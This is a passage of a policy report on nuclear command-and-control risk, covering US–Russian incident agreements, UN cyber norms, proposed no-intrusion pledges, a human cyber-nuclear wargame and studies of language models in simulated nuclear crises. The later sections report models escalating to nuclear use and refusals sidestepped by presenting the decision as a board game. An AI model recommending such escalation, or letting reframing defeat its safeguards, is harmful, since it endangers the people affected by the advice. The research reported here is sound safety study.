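The clause has still had some influence. The European Leadership Network's *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area Annex* (2016) found that comparable agreements use the same wording with minor changes. Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It* suggests drawing on the clause to prevent cyber incidents that could lead to war. The definition of interference would be worth copying, but the proximity condition would have to be dropped because a cyber operation can work from any distance.

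### Channels for the messages

The hotline dates from June 1963, eight months after the Cuban Missile Crisis. A State Department account reprinted in Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)* says that the United States used it during the 1967 Arab–Israeli war to prevent misunderstanding of its fleet movements in the Mediterranean. It was used again in the 1973 war. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to modernise it in 1971, 1984 and 1988.

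The hotline is for emergencies, but most notices are routine. In 1983 a working group in Congress proposed "crisis control centres" in both capitals to handle routine notices and provide a reliable line in a crisis. Reagan and Gorbachev agreed in 1985 to study the idea, which led to the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in 1987. These had a more modest role. Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War* notes that the two governments did not intend them to manage crises or replace the hotline. Their founding protocol, in a copy held by the United Nations, lists launch notices under Article 4 of the 1971 agreement as the first kind of message they must carry. An urgent report of interference under Article 3 would still go mainly by hotline.

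In June 2013 the two governments added three measures for cyber incidents, described in the White House's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation on Information and Communications Technology Security*. Either country could use the centres, which are staffed day and night, to make formal inquiries about "cybersecurity incidents of national concern". The two national computer emergency teams would exchange technical data on malware that appeared to come from the other's territory. A secure voice line would connect the US cybersecurity coordinator with a senior Russian security official.

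In the malware example, this arrangement would let Washington ask Moscow about the malware without first deciding that the incident could lead to war. It also covers far more than warning systems. But it doesn't require either country to report an incident, and it doesn't guarantee a truthful answer. A new working group on cyber threats first met that November, and Russia Matters lists it as suspended after the Ukraine crisis began. Obama was still able to use the hotline in October 2016, according to the same list, to warn Putin against using hackers to disrupt the US election.

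### What remains in use in 2026

The launch notices have the best public record. A separate 1988 agreement requires at least 24 hours' notice of every intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile launch, in any direction, with the planned date, launch area and impact area. Its preamble, reproduced by Russian Life (2009), reaffirms the 1971 duties. Russia stopped carrying out New START in 2023 but said it would keep sending these notices, according to TASS's *Russia, US to retain notifications on ICBM, SLBM launches under 1988 treaty* (2023).

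The launch notices continued after New START expired. When the United States tested a Minuteman III missile in March 2026, Russian Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said that the 1988 agreement "is working", according to B92's *Moscow admits* (2026). In May he announced that Russia had suspended its strategic stability dialogue with Washington, as Aris (2026) reported in *Moscow has closed the Ukraine ceasefire dialogue with the US*. Yet in August the Russian state outlet RT published a Foreign Ministry statement that Russia still sends launch notices to the United States on a reciprocal basis.

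The evidence for the other agreements is older. Russia Matters lists the 1971 agreement, the 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities and the risk reduction centres as in force in January 2020. The 1971 agreement has no end date, and ending the 1989 one takes six months' written notice. Both are probably still in force, but there is little evidence of whether anyone uses them. Alberque and colleagues note that information on compliance with the launch agreement is largely confidential. Even less is known about the use of Article 3, because other countries can see a launch, while a report of interference may be known only to the two governments.

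### The countries outside

These agreements bind only the United States and Russia. France signed an accidents agreement with the Soviet Union in 1976, and the United Kingdom signed one in 1977. Neither requires the parties to notify each other of launches. India and Pakistan signed their own accidents agreement in 2007. The four accidents agreements cover four of the 36 possible pairs among the nine nuclear-armed states. China, Israel and North Korea are not party to any of them.

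China has hotlines with the United States, Russia and India, and agreed in 2009 to exchange launch notices with Russia. It has refused a similar arrangement with the United States, citing operational security and the risk of intelligence gathering. It also has not joined the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary arrangement in which 145 countries share information about their missile and space launches.

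The dispute became public in August 2026, a month after China test-fired a submarine-launched missile. In the *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026), published by the Latvian Foreign Ministry, the United States and 40 other countries called for at least 24 hours' notice of such launches and complained that recent tests in the Pacific had come without enough notice or detail. According to Global Times' *China rejects US-led statement on missile test notification, warns against ‘political manipulation’* (2026), China's disarmament ambassador replied that China had notified the United States and others in advance, as a goodwill gesture, and that a code it had never joined could not bind it. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper, but the ambassador's legal point is correct.

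Washington has also proposed launch notices and crisis communication among the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* quotes the State Department as admitting in May 2026 that these efforts "have not yet gained consensus". If China won't promise a day's notice of a test that everyone will see, it is unlikely to promise to report a secret intrusion into its warning network. Such a report may one day go through the new US–China channel for AI incidents, but neither country is obliged to use it.

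Having a hotline does not guarantee that a state will use it. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile, which flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistani airspace. India had hotlines to Pakistan but did not use them, and it acknowledged the launch 48 hours later at a press conference. The two countries' agreement on launch notices would not have helped even if it had covered more than ballistic missiles, a narrow definition of the kind critics of arms control complain about, because nobody can give advance notice of an accident.

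### Broad and narrow wording

Article 3 of the 1971 agreement covers a laser attack on a warning satellite and at least some malware without amendment, so the claim that old agreements fail because they name narrow technologies is mostly wrong about this one. Its weaknesses are that each government judges its own duty to report, reporting reveals the victim's vulnerability to the likely attacker, and only two of the nine nuclear-armed countries are bound by it. A new list of technologies would fix none of these. The 1989 agreement also defines interference broadly, but its conditions on distance and harm exclude most cyber operations.

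Narrow wording makes compliance easier to judge. The 1988 agreement names two classes of missile and is the one that both governments demonstrably still follow. An officer can tell whether a planned launch requires notice, and the other country can see whether the missile flew in the announced window. Narrow wording leaves gaps, but a country can choose to give more notice than the agreement requires. Russia notified the United States in 2024 before striking Ukraine with an Oreshnik, an intermediate-range missile outside the two named classes.

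The AI false alarm is the critics' best evidence, because in that case the agreement's wording itself causes difficulty. But the difficulty comes from the word "unidentified", which refers to whether the warning system has identified an object, and it would be the same if a tired human analyst had made the mistake.

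## United Nations cyber norms and pledges not to attack nuclear command networks

The 1971 and 1989 agreements bind only two countries, but United Nations members have since agreed on norms for cyberspace that apply to every country. The norms are voluntary, and none mentions nuclear command. To fill that gap, some researchers want countries to pledge not to attack NC3 networks. The hardest question is whether such a pledge should also rule out spying.

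### The eleven norms of 2015

In 2015 a group of government experts from 20 countries agreed on eleven norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. Of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but India and North Korea had an expert in the group. The UN's *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015) describes the norms as voluntary and non-binding, and adds that they do not prohibit anything international law otherwise allows.

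The norm closest to nuclear command concerns critical infrastructure. Under it, states should not conduct or knowingly support cyber activity that violates their obligations under international law and intentionally damages such infrastructure or otherwise impairs its use "to provide services to the public". The United States had pushed for this norm, according to *The 2015 GGE Report*, a Council on Foreign Relations commentary.

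If a foreign intelligence service planted malware that delayed launch orders on their way from Omaha to a missile base, the United States could call the network critical infrastructure, since UN members accept that each state decides what is critical on its own territory. But a launch network serves the president and the missile crews, which is hard to describe as a service to the public. The word "otherwise" suggests that the norm's reference to public services covers damaging infrastructure as well as impairing it, because it treats damage as one way of impairing a public service. A lawyer might still argue that the reference applies only to impairment. In 2021 a UN working group also wrote of infrastructure "supporting essential services to the public", in a passage reproduced by the Cyber Policy Portal.

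The other conditions narrow the norm further. If malware released against a conventional target accidentally spreads to the launch network, any damage it does there is not intentional. A program that only copies launch orders doesn't damage or impair anything. The norm also covers only acts that already violate international law, so it adds little in wartime, when a military command network is probably a lawful target.

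The norm gives nuclear command networks some indirect protection. American launch orders travel partly over telephone lines and undersea cables, and command posts need electricity. An attacker who shut down a public telephone network to stop a launch order would also cut off ordinary callers, and the norm plainly covers that harm.

The norm applies to any cyber activity, whatever the tool. Its gaps lie in what it protects and in its deference to existing law. Under another of the eleven norms, states should not harm the information systems of another country's computer emergency response teams, the specialists who deal with cyber incidents, or use their own teams for attacks. This is closer to what nuclear command would need, because it is a no-attack pledge for a named class of systems and has no condition about services to the public. Diplomats could write a similar pledge for nuclear command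 networks if their governments wanted one.

### The 2025 report and the Global Mechanism

A working group open to all UN members took over the subject and adopted its final report by consensus on 11 July 2025. The UN's *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025) reaffirms the eleven norms but doesn't mention nuclear command or nuclear weapons. The 2015 report doesn't discuss them either. The 2025 report expresses concern about malicious activity against undersea cables and satellite communications because of their importance to the internet. States agreed that they could develop more norms over time and left several proposals under discussion.

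Those discussions have moved to the Global Mechanism, a permanent body that the General Assembly established in resolution 80/16. Its five subjects are threats, norms, international law, confidence-building measures and capacity development, according to Digital Watch's *UN launches Global Mechanism on ICT security, elects chair for 2026–2027*. An organisational session in early 2026 produced no substantive outcome, and Global Partners Digital (2026), which follows the talks, wrote that it was not meant to.

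The first full session ran from 20 to 24 July. NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), from a Russian information-security association, describes discussions on the same five subjects and Russia's call for legally binding agreements. EEAS's *EU promotes global cooperation on cybersecurity at first UN Global Mechanism session* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service, emphasizes hospitals, critical infrastructure and ransomware. Nuclear command is not a separate subject in the mechanism. Its members could set up a temporary group on it, but only by consensus, so any nuclear-armed state could block it.

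The UN talks produced a global directory of officials to contact about cyber incidents. Governments have had it since May 2024, and the UN Secretariat tests it every six months. The directory might help a government that found an intruder to ask another government for an explanation. It offers all UN members roughly what the 2013 US–Russian measures offered those two countries, but no government has to use it or answer truthfully.

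### Spying that looks like preparation for attack

The UN norms concentrate on damage, but an intrusion into a nuclear command network can be dangerous before it damages anything. *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability* (Perkovich, Levite and colleagues, 2021) is the fullest public study of this problem, and comes from a joint project of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies. It explains that states are strongly tempted to spy on a rival's command network because they might learn whether the rival is preparing a nuclear strike, which is among the most valuable intelligence a state can have.

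The spying state may have no hostile plan. It may even want to confirm that its rival's deterrent works. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* (Lindsay, 2019) points out that this would make both sides safer in most circumstances. But a defender who finds the malware cannot tell why it was planted. A satellite that photographs a command post cannot disable it, while a program that copies the post's messages may also be able to block or alter them. Even if the program has no destructive part, its owner may be able to add one later. Stuxnet gathered information about Iran's enrichment plant before it began interfering with valves and rotors.

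The defender is therefore likely to assume the worst. In a crisis, its leaders may fear they are about to lose control of their missiles and consider launching while they still can. In calmer times they would probably do nothing so drastic, but they would enter the next crisis more suspicious.

Defenders often don't know their own networks well. Perkovich and colleagues describe NC3 systems as mixtures of old and new parts, modified piecemeal over decades, that even the few people with full security clearance struggle to understand. A fault in such a system can look like sabotage. Secrecy also separates the people who run nuclear networks from those who conduct cyber operations, and a leader who approves an intrusion may never hear how the other side could interpret it.

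The defender may also blame the wrong country. During the 2018 Winter Olympics, attackers used malware containing false clues that pointed to North Korea. Investigators eventually traced the malware to Russia. Russian hackers have taken over Iranian hackers' tools and used them against targets in at least 35 countries. In a crisis between the United States and China, a third state could exploit such confusion, and either country could do the same by posing as someone else.

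The problem is worse when one system serves both nuclear and conventional forces, which is called entanglement. Acton, a nuclear policy specialist at Carnegie, warned in 2018 that a state could mistake an attack on such a system for the start of an attack on its nuclear forces. Cyber operations against these systems may be especially risky, and China seems particularly worried about them. Acton's *Cyber Warfare and Inadvertent Escalation* (2020) argues that cyber warfare makes a conventional war more likely to turn nuclear without either side intending it.

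Few actual operations are publicly known. Lindsay describes a Cold War programme named Canopy Wing, in which the US military combined electronic warfare and information operations to weaken Soviet control of nuclear and conventional forces. Warsaw Pact officials learned of it through spies, and according to one account it "sent ice-cold shivers down our spines". Israel reportedly used cyber operations to disable Syrian air defences during its 2007 raid on a nuclear facility. The United States may have manipulated data inside North Korean missile systems, and Lindsay attributes Stuxnet to the United States and Israel. Of these, only Canopy Wing concerned the command of a working nuclear force. The cases are good evidence that states will plan such operations, but they do not show that anyone has disabled a nuclear command network.

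### Why secret access can lead to war

Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay identified a different danger in their article *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (2017), and Lindsay returned to it in 2019. It can arise without panic or misread malware, even if both governments reason carefully.

Nuclear weapons deter because the other side knows about them, but a state that has gained the access it needs to disable its rival's command network by cyberattack has to keep that access secret. If the state revealed it, the rival would look for the weakness and repair it. The two governments therefore enter a crisis with different beliefs about who would win a war.

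An example with invented numbers shows the effect. Countries A and B both claim an island, which A values at 100 points. A would win a conventional war and lose 15 points in the fighting, but B's nuclear missiles would then do A another 300 points of damage. War would leave A 215 points worse off. B knows this and offers A fishing rights worth 20 points, which A accepts.

Now suppose that A's intelligence service had broken into B's command network before the talks, and A is 95% confident it can stop the missiles from launching. The expected damage from retaliation falls from 300 points to 15. War is now worth 100 − 15 − 15 = 70 points to A, so it rejects the fishing rights and demands at least 70 points. B still believes war would be a disaster for A, so it takes the demand for a bluff and refuses.

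If q is A's confidence that its access will work, A prefers war to B's offer when

100 − 15 − 300(1 − q) > 20

which is true when q is above about 78%. B might have conceded 70 points if it had known about the access and been unable to remove it. But A cannot prove its strength without showing B what to repair, after which war would again cost A 215 points. Deals that both would prefer to war still exist, but no offer that B considers reasonable is now acceptable to A. Lindsay calls this the cyber commitment problem and describes the result as a closing of the bargaining range, the set of settlements that both sides would choose over fighting.

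A may also be wrong about its access. If the true chance of stopping the missiles is only 50%, A loses 65 points on average by going to war. B will probably change its systems once fighting begins, so A has a reason to strike before its access stops working.

The example also shows why the danger is limited. If A would lose 3,000 points from retaliation instead of 300, it would need to be about 98% confident before it preferred war. Few intelligence services could honestly promise that level of confidence. The operation against Iran's centrifuges took years to prepare, and a nuclear command network should be a harder target. Lindsay considers this the most dangerous of the paper's 21 routes to escalation, but thinks all of them are very unlikely. The risk is greatest where a strong cyber power faces a small arsenal with weak cyber defences, as the United States does with North Korea.

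The layout of a network also affects that confidence. Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, argues that an attacker can be most confident of success against a network with a few large hubs and few routes between them. Separating nuclear from conventional systems makes the attacker more confident still, because it knows what it is hitting. States still have good reasons to concentrate launch authority in a few places, because this helps prevent an unauthorised launch (the "never" requirement), but the same layout can make it harder to ensure that an authorised launch goes ahead (the "always" requirement).

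Other researchers doubt that cyber operations lead to escalation at all. Schneider reviews studies of past incidents, conventional wars, wargames and surveys, which mostly find that states respond to cyberattacks with restraint. These findings are reassuring about cyber conflict in general, but they are weaker evidence about nuclear command, where there is no known case of a successful attack. Schneider worries more about attacks that corrupt a command centre's data than about attacks that shut the centre down. Modern centres use AI to combine information from many sensors, and the less their operators understand the software, the more easily a small manipulation could make them distrust everything on their screens.

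### What a pledge could cover

A pledge could reduce these dangers if it kept states out of each other's command networks, but a one-sentence promise would leave unclear which systems it covers and whether it bans spying. The table compares the main ways Perkovich and colleagues considered for resolving those questions. The last column is partly inference, because they wrote little about how states would verify compliance with each version.

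| Proposal | What it would protect | Spying through computers | How a state might check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed list | Types of system that both sides define, such as command posts, warning satellites, the links between them and their power supplies | Forbidden | Search its own systems for intruders |
| Each side's own list | Systems that the owner chooses to name to the other side | Forbidden on the named systems | Search the named systems |
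| Notify and withdraw | Whatever the victim considers part of its core network when it finds an intruder | Must stop when the victim objects, unless the intruder can give a reassuring explanation | See whether the intruder leaves |
| Approval by top leaders | Nuclear weapons and NC3, against deliberate attack by any means | Allowed, unless leaders extend the rule to it | No reliable way |
| Satellites only | Warning satellites and other strategic satellites, against some or all kinds of attack | Probably allowed | Watch for loss of service, then work out the cause |

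The agreed list gives the widest protection. It would forbid spying through computers, but each side could still spy with satellites, intercepted signals and human agents. This largely avoids the problem of telling espionage from attack, because any intrusion would break the pledge, whatever its purpose. However, each state would have to give up a very valuable source of intelligence.

With separate lists, each government decides how much to reveal. It could keep some systems off its list, but the other side could then enter those systems without breaking the pledge. The two lists don't have to match, and one side could share a list without receiving one.

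A notify-and-withdraw arrangement would require no list. If the United States found what it believed to be Chinese malware in a core system, it would tell China, and China would have to remove the malware or explain itself. If China were not responsible, it could help find out who was. This combines the report required by the 1971 agreement with the remedy in the 1989 one, but the victim would still have to tell its main suspect what it had found.

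Any of these could be limited to peacetime. That would make them easier to accept and would still help prevent a misunderstood intrusion from starting a crisis. But the protection would lapse once fighting began, when an attack on a shared network could most easily turn a conventional war into a nuclear one.

### Objections and replies

The Chinese participants in the joint study generally welcomed a ban on intrusion, while the Americans mostly thought it unwise or impractical. The split follows the balance of power, since the Chinese experts believed that the United States could penetrate China's command systems and probably would in a war, but doubted that China could do as much in return. China would therefore have given up less than the United States under a mutual ban.

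The Americans' main objection was that a ban would weaken deterrence. They assumed that China would start any war, and wanted to keep the option of disrupting its missiles. Strategists call this damage limitation, which means destroying or disabling enemy weapons before they can be used. The objection is serious because, once a nuclear war had begun, stopping even a few missiles could save millions of lives.

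Lindsay's argument partly answers the objection. A specific capability that has to stay secret cannot deter in the way a visible missile can, and it may make war more likely by making its owner overconfident. The owner accepts a higher risk of starting a nuclear war in exchange for a chance to limit the damage from one. But a general belief that American hackers are very good may deter a rival, even if it knows nothing about a particular operation.

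The Chinese experts added that a ban would reduce the pressure on China to build more nuclear weapons and keep them at higher readiness. This made a ban more attractive in 2021 than it does now, because China has since moved ahead with both and a ban is unlikely to reverse that. It might still affect how quickly China thinks it must be able to launch.

The other major objection is that compliance would be hard to verify. Lindsay thinks cyber arms control inherently lacks credibility, because cyber operations depend on deception and a treaty would require states to promise not to deceive. A state that finds no intruder in its network cannot tell whether the other side has kept its word or hidden its intrusion well. Perkovich and colleagues accept that neither side could easily prove its restraint, and report that the American experts doubted China would honour a pledge anyway.

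The notify-and-withdraw procedure handles this problem best because the victim has to check only what happens after it finds malware. But reporting the malware reveals to the intruder that its method no longer works, and the victim loses the chance to watch what the program does. An intruder can also remove one program and leave another. The procedure would be more useful for resolving a single alarming discovery than for proving that a network is clean.

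A pledge might also make it easier to recognise interference by a third party, since each side would have some reason to think the other was not responsible. This works only if both sides already trust the pledge to some extent. The study therefore considers a separate promise by each government to control hackers who act under its direction, from its territory or with its tools. On this promise the positions were reversed. The Americans favoured it, while the Chinese doubted that it was feasible in the political climate of the time.

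Shared networks make it hard to define which systems a pledge should protect, because they serve both nuclear and conventional forces. Protecting them would shield much of a country's ordinary war effort, and a government might move more conventional traffic onto them for that protection. Leaving them out would exclude the systems where Acton sees the greatest risk of misunderstanding. States could separate their networks, but this is expensive and, on Schneider's argument, would also give an attacker a clearer target. A pledge about satellites avoids some of the difficulty, because the two sides could name the satellites without explaining everything they do or where the command network ends.

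Washington has relied more on threats. It has said it would consider any means at its disposal in response to cyber aggression, which could include using nuclear weapons after an attack on NC3. Such a threat needs no agreement or inspection, and may well discourage deliberate attacks. It does much less to deter espionage that the victim mistakes for an attack, because the spy does not expect to provoke a war. Perkovich and colleagues warn that it could even encourage spying, because other countries would want to know whether the United States was preparing to strike over an intrusion it had blamed on the wrong state.

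The United States and China have also disagreed about how to begin talking. American officials wanted China to acknowledge its offensive cyber capabilities first, while Chinese officials wanted the United States to admit that its own were superior and could threaten China's deterrent. Perkovich and Levite (2021) argue in *How Cyber Ops Increase the Risk of Accidental Nuclear War* that neither country needs to wait for the other before taking precautions. Each could require its top leaders to approve any operation that might reach a nuclear command network, after specialists had assessed how the malware might spread and what the other side would think if it found the malware. The American experts in the joint study also suggested exercises that bring together cyber operators and the people who run nuclear forces.

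These precautions mostly avoid the verification problem, because a government has its own reasons not to start a nuclear war by accident. They would not stop a leader who understood the risk and approved the operation anyway.

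## Simulated nuclear crises with cyber weapons and language models

Researchers have to use simulated crises to study how leaders would behave, because there has been no known successful cyberattack on a nuclear command network and no war in which both sides used nuclear weapons. Some simulations put people in charge of imaginary countries, and others use language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. People in a wargame at least resemble those who would decide in a real crisis, while simulations with a language model mostly show how that model behaves, which matters if governments use it for decision support.

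### Cabinets with a way into the enemy's network

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) provides the main evidence about people. The researchers ran the same wargame with 580 players in 115 teams, at universities, military colleges and a US nuclear weapons laboratory, in Norway, Argentina and Thailand, and online. About 71% of the players were American and 73% were men. More than half were senior professionals with at least 15 years' experience, and about one in six had nuclear expertise. The rest ranged from students to a former head of state.

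Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of "Our State", whose neighbour, "Other State", has equal forces, including nuclear weapons. In the first crisis, Other State stirs up an uprising in a border region, claims the territory and threatens to defend it by any means. In the second, it invades, readies its nuclear forces and considers using them first. Teams wrote a plan for each crisis, choosing from 16 kinds of action. Each player then explained their reasons in a survey.

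Schneider and colleagues randomly assigned each team one of four starting positions. Some teams had an exploit, a way of breaking into Other State's NC3 that would probably stop it from launching nuclear weapons. Some had a vulnerability, meaning that intelligence reported that Other State had the same kind of exploit. Some had both, and a control group had neither. The briefings described the exploit and the vulnerability in nearly identical words, with the same doubts about how long the access or its effects would last. If players trusted their own exploit more than they feared Other State's, the difference did not come from the briefings.

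| What the team had | Nuclear alert, first crisis | Used exploit, first crisis | Used exploit, second crisis | Used nuclear weapons, second crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 45% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | about 22% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | had none | had none | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | had none | had none | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first crisis, but 9% of teams did in the second. The share of teams that put their nuclear forces on alert rose from 33% to 81%, and was close to 90% among teams with an exploit. The exploit was so attractive that, after the invasion, just over 30% of the teams without one included one in their plans.

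In the teams with only a vulnerability, 60% of players in the first crisis and 48% in the second said it made them more restrained about nuclear use, although many scholars had expected vulnerability to be the greater danger. No team's plan connected a decision to use nuclear weapons with fear about its own network. One player doubted whether "our nuclear deterrence was real".

The exploit made teams bolder. After the invasion, 43 teams described counterforce plans, meaning plans to disable or destroy Other State's nuclear weapons. Of these, 20 relied on hacking alone, 19 combined it with other attacks such as air strikes, and only four left hacking out. Many players considered the exploit less escalatory than a conventional strike because it was covert. This fits Lindsay's argument that secret access makes its owner readier to fight. Lindsay also argues that secret access makes bargaining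 fail, but the game could not test this because players could not offer Other State a deal or have one refused.

Vulnerability did lead many teams to take dangerous steps to protect their ability to retaliate. They authorised lower commanders in advance to launch, which is called predelegation, or automated the launch. One team planned to move its NC3 to "an autonomous level". Another told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a successful attack on its NC3, even if no nuclear weapon had landed. Under that order, a technical fault that looked like hacking could start a nuclear war.

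These plans complicate Shanahan's view that banning automated launch authority is the easy part. A government that believes an enemy can block its launch orders may see automation as the only way to keep its deterrent. States would therefore find it easier to keep a rule on human control if they also stayed out of each other's command networks.

### The limits of a one-move game

Each team made one move per crisis, and nobody played Other State. A team that used its exploit never learned whether it had worked and never faced retaliation. Schneider and colleagues accepted this so that they could compare the teams under the same conditions. Many teams made plans such as "if Other State does this, we will do that", but a team that had seen its exploit fail might have been much more careful the next time.

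The exploit was also a deliberate worst case, strong enough to reveal an effect if there was one. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that a real exploit of this kind would probably require a highly centralised network with few backups. An adviser could not honestly promise a president that an exploit would work this well against a network as sprawling as the American one. The rates of use in the game are probably higher than they would be with a realistic exploit.

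Few teams used nuclear weapons. If the four groups were about equal in size, 21% is around six teams and 11% is around three, so the difference between them could easily be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for why roughly nine teams with an exploit used nuclear weapons while no team without one did. The rates of exploit use are more reliable because they involve most of the teams that had the choice.

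Players responded much less to general information about a rival's technology. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports on crisis games in early 2023 with players who had at least ten years' experience in national security. The games varied what players knew about how far a rival power had adopted AI, and this had no observable effect on their strategy. Unlike having an exploit, knowing about a rival's use of AI does not give a cabinet a new way to act.

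### Language models as national leaders

In early experiments, language models both played the leaders and decided what happened next. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, as decision-makers for invented nations, while another model described the consequences of their actions. All five showed some escalation, often through arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. According to Fujimoto and Benz, a 2025 study found similar results across 12 newer models.

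Matlin (2026), in *Position*, points out that if a language model also judges the results of these games, it may introduce escalation that no player chose. Matlin argues that the games are useful for exposing a model's failures but should not inform military planning unless someone can make an auditable case that this is safe.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) avoided the problem by using fixed rules to decide the results. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as the leaders of two fictional superpowers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The seven scenarios included a test of alliances, a race for minerals and a feared first strike. Both sides moved at the same time. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement.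 The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities.

Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games and threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76%. *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, King's College London's announcement of the study, instead gives 95% as the share of scenarios with threats of nuclear strikes, a milder finding. The share of games with actual nuclear use may be slightly below 95%, because Payne counts any action ranked 450 or above on a hidden scale as tactical use, and two of those actions, ranked 850 and 950, are threats. Payne notes that three times a model made a strategic threat before either side had crossed the nuclear threshold.

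All-out nuclear war was rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times by accident. Under the simulation's rules, accidents occur in 5% to 15% of nuclear-level moves and replace the chosen action with a more extreme one. In one case, GPT-5.2 had chosen several tactical strikes "strictly limited to military targets", and an accident turned them into an attack on the enemy's capital and population centres.

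No model chose any of the eight concessions on offer. The most conciliatory action they took was returning all forces to their starting positions, which made up 7% of choices. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear moves.

GPT-5.2's behavior changed most when a scenario had a deadline. Without one, it reached Payne's threshold for tactical nuclear use in 17% of its games and never beat another model. With one, it reached the threshold in every game and won six out of eight. Payne suspects that OpenAI's training with human feedback gave the model a preference for restraint that severe pressure could overcome, but acknowledges that outsiders cannot confirm this. The deadline may not fully explain the change, because the scenarios with deadlines also had different stories. In one of them, the leader's government faces overthrow, and the instructions include the words "all options must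 be considered".

The rules encouraged escalation. In each turn, the side that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and a large enough territorial lead won the game. Both sides lost forces, but victory depended on territory, not on how many people died. In the first-strike scenario, each leader's instructions stated that success "requires decisive nuclear action". A model that escalated under those conditions was partly responding to these incentives and instructions.

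Payne's results are therefore good evidence that these models will choose nuclear weapons when the instructions urge it and the rules reward it. This matters for deployed systems because a frightened official could write an equally alarming prompt. But the results cannot show how often a system would recommend nuclear use in a real crisis, and newer models have since replaced all three.

### A benchmark with 380,000 answers

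In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models much simpler questions, far more often. Two experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about crises and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The team turned these into 9,514 prompts by substituting real countries and adding sentences that changed the framing. Each model answered every prompt five times. In the crisis scenarios, it could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use.

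The share of crisis answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended a threat, not use. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended nuclear use. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended it most often, in 1.9% of its answers, although it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation.

That seems to contradict Payne's 95%, and GPT-5.2 took part in both experiments. Part of the difference lies in what each experiment counts. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, with two choices per turn, or about 31 choices per game. If a model had an independent 2% chance of using nuclear weapons at each choice, the probability of at least one use in a game would be

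1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 47%

Choices in a real game affect one another, so this is only an illustration. But it shows how a rare recommendation can become a common outcome in a long crisis. Payne's rules and prompts probably explain much of the remaining difference.

The models often gave different answers to the same prompt. All five answers matched for only 43% of crisis prompts, and for 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. One officer might receive a recommendation to threaten nuclear war, while a colleague who asked the same question might not. Jensen and colleagues ran the models at a setting that allows random variation and shuffled the order of the options each time. A government could reduce the variation by changing the setting, but more repeatable answers would not necessarily be better ones.

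The share of answers that chose a nuclear option also depended on which country the model advised. Averaged across models, it was 31% for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. This may partly reflect real policy, since Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. Adding sentences to the prompt about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised the share by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 each for GPT-5.2 and GLM, but had no significant effect on the other five models.

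The language of the prompt can also affect what a model recommends. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models one scenario in different languages. Only the model's side had nuclear weapons, and launching them was always the best move under the rules. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English. Touchent presented the decision as a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. A refusal in a simple safety test is therefore weak evidence of what a model will do when the same question is worded differently.

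The benchmark has no human answers, so it cannot show whether the models are more hawkish than officials would be. An earlier US–China wargame without nuclear weapons included national security experts, and Jensen and colleagues report that the models could be more aggressive than the experts. The benchmark also left out options a real adviser might propose, such as consulting allies or asking for more information. When the team added "None of the above" to a sample of crisis prompts, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers.

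*Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), by Scale AI, which built the benchmark with CSIS, opposes letting AI make nuclear decisions. AI is more likely to be used for decision support. A military system would have its own instructions, documents and tools, so it could behave quite differently from the public model it is built on and would need separate tests.

### Why the models escalate

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, argue that games between language models provide data about the models, not about human leaders. They suspect that the models escalate because of the text they were trained on. The classic books on nuclear strategy focus on threats and resolve, and there is much less writing on how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, since deterrence depends on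 being believed, and they express their doubts in private meetings that are not in any model's training data.

This is plausible, but nobody has shown it. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran their own game between two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute and concluded that the source of the escalation is still unknown. Researchers could narrow it down by changing one thing at a time, for instance by replaying Payne's scenarios with a rule that nuclear use loses territory. If the models still escalated, the scoring could not be the main cause.

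### Whether a promise would survive a crisis

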